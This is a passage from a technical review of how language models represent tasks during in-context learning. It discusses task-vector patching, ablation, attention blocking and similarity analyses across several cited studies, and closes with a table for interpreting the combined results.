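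Later layers can also compensate for the removal. If one removes the task component at layer 15, attention heads at layer 16 may copy it from the demonstrations again. Repeating the removal at every later layer prevents this, but may also remove part of the answer if the model represents the answer along the same direction. One can instead remove the component once and block attention to the demonstrations in all later layers.

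### Injecting a conflicting task

A third test gives the model demonstrations of one task and inserts the vector of another. Hendel and colleagues found that the model mostly followed the vector, but they tried only three pairs of tasks. A larger test should use tasks that share inputs but have different answers. For example, given "cold", the English-to-French task gives "froid" and the antonym task gives "hot". The test should measure how often the answer fits the demonstrations, the vector or neither. As a control, inserting the demonstrated task's own vector, taken from other prompts, shows how much the insertion itself harms performance when the vector and demonstrations agree.

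Yan and colleagues added a stricter control to the task-mixture experiment described earlier. When they assigned the task vectors to the wrong tasks, or rotated them within the same plane, the distance from the target predictions was 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the correct vectors. So the effect depended on the particular vectors, not just on making a change within the plane they span.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* replaces only the part of the hidden state that lies in a low-dimensional task subspace. The researchers estimated this subspace at layer 30 from prompts with 12 demonstrations, covering 34 relations such as country to capital. Swapping that part between relations redirected the predictions towards the injected relation. This swap is closer to what a cosine measures than replacing the whole state, which also transfers information about the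 format, the dummy query and everything else at that position.

A task vector may be relevant even if inserting it doesn't change which task the model performs, because the original demonstrations are still in the prompt. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, replacing the hidden state at the last demonstration token or the first query token did not switch Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to the other task at any of its 28 layers. Zeroing the hidden state at the last demonstration token at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, so the model evidently had the information elsewhere. These results are compatible with those of Hendel and colleagues, who patched a different position, the last separator.

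A successful intervention is weaker evidence if the injected vector is several times stronger than its natural counterpart, because the vector may override signals it wouldn't conflict with in ordinary use. It therefore helps to report the vector's strength relative to the range in normal few-shot prompts.

### Blocking attention to the demonstrations

The remaining test doesn't use a task vector. *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) blocks attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onward by adding −∞ to the attention scores of the demonstration tokens, which makes their attention weights zero. If the model still does the task with attention blocked from layer 14, it must have moved the necessary information out of the demonstrations by then.

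Their main task was translation between English and French with five examples. They marked inputs and outputs only with "Q:" and "A:" so that the format wouldn't reveal the task. Performance stayed near zero if the block began in the early layers, rose steeply over a few middle layers, and then levelled off. It levelled off around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B and between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in Bloom 3B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it levelled off around layer 16 of 32 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English. Blocking attention to the query as well delayed the rise, so attention to the query was still necessary in later layers where attention to the examples no longer was.

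In GPT-Neo and Bloom, the number of examples had little effect on the layer where performance levelled off. A similarity curve that rises with the number of examples is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises the task at an earlier layer.

This test shows when the information leaves the demonstrations but not where it goes, which could be the last separator, the query words or both. Blocking only the last separator's attention to the demonstrations would help distinguish these cases. Blocking also increases the remaining attention weights, because the weights must sum to 1. If a head normally gives 90% of its attention to the demonstrations and 10% to the query, blocking the demonstrations raises its attention to the query to 100%. This increase could cause some of the drop in performance.

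The steep rise may not occur on every task either. Sia and colleagues found only a gradual change when a Llama 2 model generated code, a task it did poorly. The string-length rules from the previous section would be another useful test, because the answer tokens seem to matter more for them than the last separator does.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports that this transfer happens in two steps in Gemma-2 2B. The first step puts the examples in context, and it matters more for some tasks than others. In the second step, the higher layers combine the representations of individual examples to identify the task. Blocking all attention to the examples from an early layer onward interrupts both steps.

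### Does similarity predict whether a vector works?

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested directly whether similar task vectors have similar effects. The study covers 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each task has eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". A vector from one template can be tested on the seven others, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across all tasks and models.

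Each task vector is the average hidden state at the final token of few-shot prompts minus the same average for zero-shot prompts. Nadaf added the vectors to the hidden states of zero-shot prompts at different layers, with multipliers from 0.5 to 5, and reported the accuracy at the best setting. On the template they came from, the past-tense vectors reached 82 to 98% and the plural vectors 85 to 100%, but vectors for spelling words backwards mostly failed. Accuracy usually fell only slightly on other templates. In base Llama, accuracy on antonyms was 74% both within and across templates, while accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation fell from 83% to 66%.

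Cosine similarity between two templates' vectors poorly predicted this transfer, with correlations from −0.20 in base Mistral to +0.13 in instruction-tuned Gemma. The task a pair of templates came from explained 40 to 58% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. How well the vector worked on its own template predicted transfer better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

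Many vectors were similar but transferred badly. Among cases with a cosine above 0.80, between 35% and 78% had a transfer accuracy below 0.40, depending on the model. These percentages overstate the problem. In base Llama, the vectors for synonyms, object colours and first letters had an average accuracy of only 0.36 on their own templates, so most transfers for these tasks would fall below 0.40 however similar the vectors were. Nadaf reports the same overall conclusion with percentile thresholds.

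The correlations also pool many layers, counting each pair once per layer. Pooling could hide a relationship if vectors are very similar in late layers, where adding them has little effect. A correlation at each task's best layer would be more informative.

The template "The capital of {X} is" already specifies the task, so subtracting the zero-shot state may remove much of the task information from the vector and leave an instruction to answer briefly. Base Llama scored only 8% on capitals without demonstrations, which suggests the answer format was part of the difficulty. Adding the antonym vector to a capital prompt would show how much of the improvement is specific to the task.

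Even without these problems, the study would be only indirect evidence about similarity profiles, because it measures cosines between task vectors, not between a task vector and hidden states. Its results are a good reason not to infer an effect from a high cosine, but they don't show that a profile would fail to find the layer where patching works.

Nadaf also compared the layers where adding vectors works with those where the logit lens reveals the answer. According to the abstract, adding vectors works best at layers 2 to 8, but the best layer averaged over tasks is about 11 in Llama, 13 in Mistral and 21 in Gemma, which has 42 layers. The answers usually became readable later, with a median gap of 12 layers. This makes sense if the vector specifies the task and the remaining layers compute the answer. But an early best layer doesn't show that the model normally forms a usable task vector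 there, because a multiplier of 5 can make a weak component strong.

In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, vectors worked even though the logit lens almost never found the answer at any layer. In five of these, a small neural network trained on the hidden states could recover the answer. Some of the remaining discrepancy may come from the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction. Yet after Nadaf added the capital vector in base Llama, the right answer was among the top ten tokens for at most 8% of queries at any layer, while accuracy averaged 67%. An answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, so it probably often came after the first token, the only one the logit lens covered. The same kind of scoring would also accept "apple" when the task is to give the first letter of "apple", because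 the word contains "a".

Adding vectors and patching hidden states didn't always work best at the same layers. When Nadaf patched states between runs that used vectors from different templates, recovery in instruction-tuned Llama was concentrated in layers 24 to 32, far above the average best layer for adding vectors. For English to Spanish, patching recovered at most 20% in any model, although adding a vector gave 80 to 91% accuracy. The layer where a vector works should therefore be reported together with the intervention used.

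### Vectors trained to work where the model doesn't form them

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example of a vector that works in unusual places. The researchers added a vector to a zero-shot prompt and trained it by gradient descent to make the correct answer more likely, keeping the model's weights fixed. The table shows the average accuracy over seven datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, with the vector at layer 16. With eight demonstrations and no vector, accuracy was slightly under 0.80.

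| Vector | At the last token | At the fourth token | At the last token, with eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot state copied from another query | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Sum of attention-head outputs | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Trained vector | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The trained vector works almost as well at the fourth token, which is usually just part of the query. The later layers can evidently use task information at that position, but in-context learning may not normally put it there. Trained vectors also keep some of their effect in late layers where the extracted ones fail. If a patching curve falls after layer 16, the reason may therefore be that the extracted vector no longer suits the remaining layers, which might still be able to use a different task vector.

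Yang and colleagues then examined what happens to an injected vector θ on its way to the output. Using sentiment classification, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the change in the final hidden state from noisy copies of θ, and split it into two parts:

$$\theta W \approx \Delta h_{\text{final}}, \qquad W = Q\Sigma.$$

Q rotates the vector and Σ stretches it along certain directions. Q rotated vectors injected early by a large amount, towards the output vectors for "positive" and "negative". The logit lens gave unrelated tokens for these vectors before rotation and words relevant to the task afterwards. Q rotated vectors injected late much less, and the effect came mainly from the stretching.

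Later layers could re-encode the task through such a rotation, and a fixed reference would not detect the re-encoded task. The linear map was fitted around trained vectors on one task, so it doesn't show that the model's own task vectors rotate in the same way, but it is a reason to check later layers with new references.

Trained vectors from repeated runs on one task were similar, and those from different tasks were mostly well separated. The exception was a pair of inference datasets that both used the labels "true" and "false", whose vectors were moderately similar. A high cosine between two tasks may therefore mean that they share answers rather than a rule.

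### Recognising the task and learning its rule

The difference between information about the possible answers and information about the rule matters for interpreting all of these interventions. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separated the two by changing the labels. With random labels, the demonstrations still show which answers are possible, so the model can recognise a familiar task and apply what it learned in training. With abstract symbols as labels, it has to learn the mapping from the demonstrations. More demonstrations improved performance with abstract symbols but not with random labels.

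Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads responsible for recognition and for learning. They scored a head for recognition by how much of its output lies in the subspace spanned by the labels' output vectors. For learning, they measured how far the output favours the correct label over the others, relative to the recognition score. In sentiment classification, a recognition head makes both "positive" and "negative" more likely than unrelated words, while a learning head favours the correct label.

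In Llama3-8B with eight demonstrations, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads cut that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. This contrast partly results from how the heads were selected, because recognition heads are defined as those that write most strongly towards the labels.

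Changing the prompts provides more independent evidence. Removing the learning heads made little difference when the letters of the demonstration texts were scrambled, which left no rule to learn. Replacing the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1" greatly reduced the effect of removing recognition heads.

The two groups also gave different task vectors. On classification, vectors from recognition heads raised zero-shot accuracy to about the few-shot level, and vectors from learning heads helped less. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, vectors from learning heads did better.

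A successful patch on a classification task may therefore supply only the list of possible answers. Recording the share of valid labels as well as accuracy in every test would help check this. If removing the reference component makes the model answer "film" instead of "positive", the removal probably affected recognition. If it makes the model answer "negative" for good reviews, the component probably contained part of the rule. A reference dominated by recognition could also give a profile that levels off after a few demonstrations while the model is still learning the rule.

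### Reading the similarity and patching curves together

The table applies when the similarity profile uses centred states, a reference computed from separate prompts, and mismatched tasks as a baseline, and when the patch copies a few-shot state into the same layer of a zero-shot prompt. A peak is a maximum that clearly exceeds the controls and recurs across tasks. Two peaks agree if their uncertainty intervals overlap.

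| Pattern | Claim it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity and patching peak at about the same layer | The state there resembles the task vector and contains enough information to induce the task. | Remove the component along the reference in few-shot prompts, there and in later layers. Then inject a conflicting task. |
| Only similarity peaks | The state resembles the reference, but the model may not use that direction, or one position may not contain enough of the task. | Change the reference layer to see whether the peak moves. Then patch the answer tokens too, and try adding the vector instead of overwriting the state. |
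| Only patching peaks | The state is sufficient to induce the task, but the effective information may lie in a direction the reference misses. | Build a new reference at that layer, train a probe there, and patch only the component along the new reference. |
| Neither peaks | The tests give no evidence for a usable task vector at this position. The model may still do the task by other means. | Confirm that the model can do the task, block attention to the demonstrations layer by layer, and patch several positions together. |
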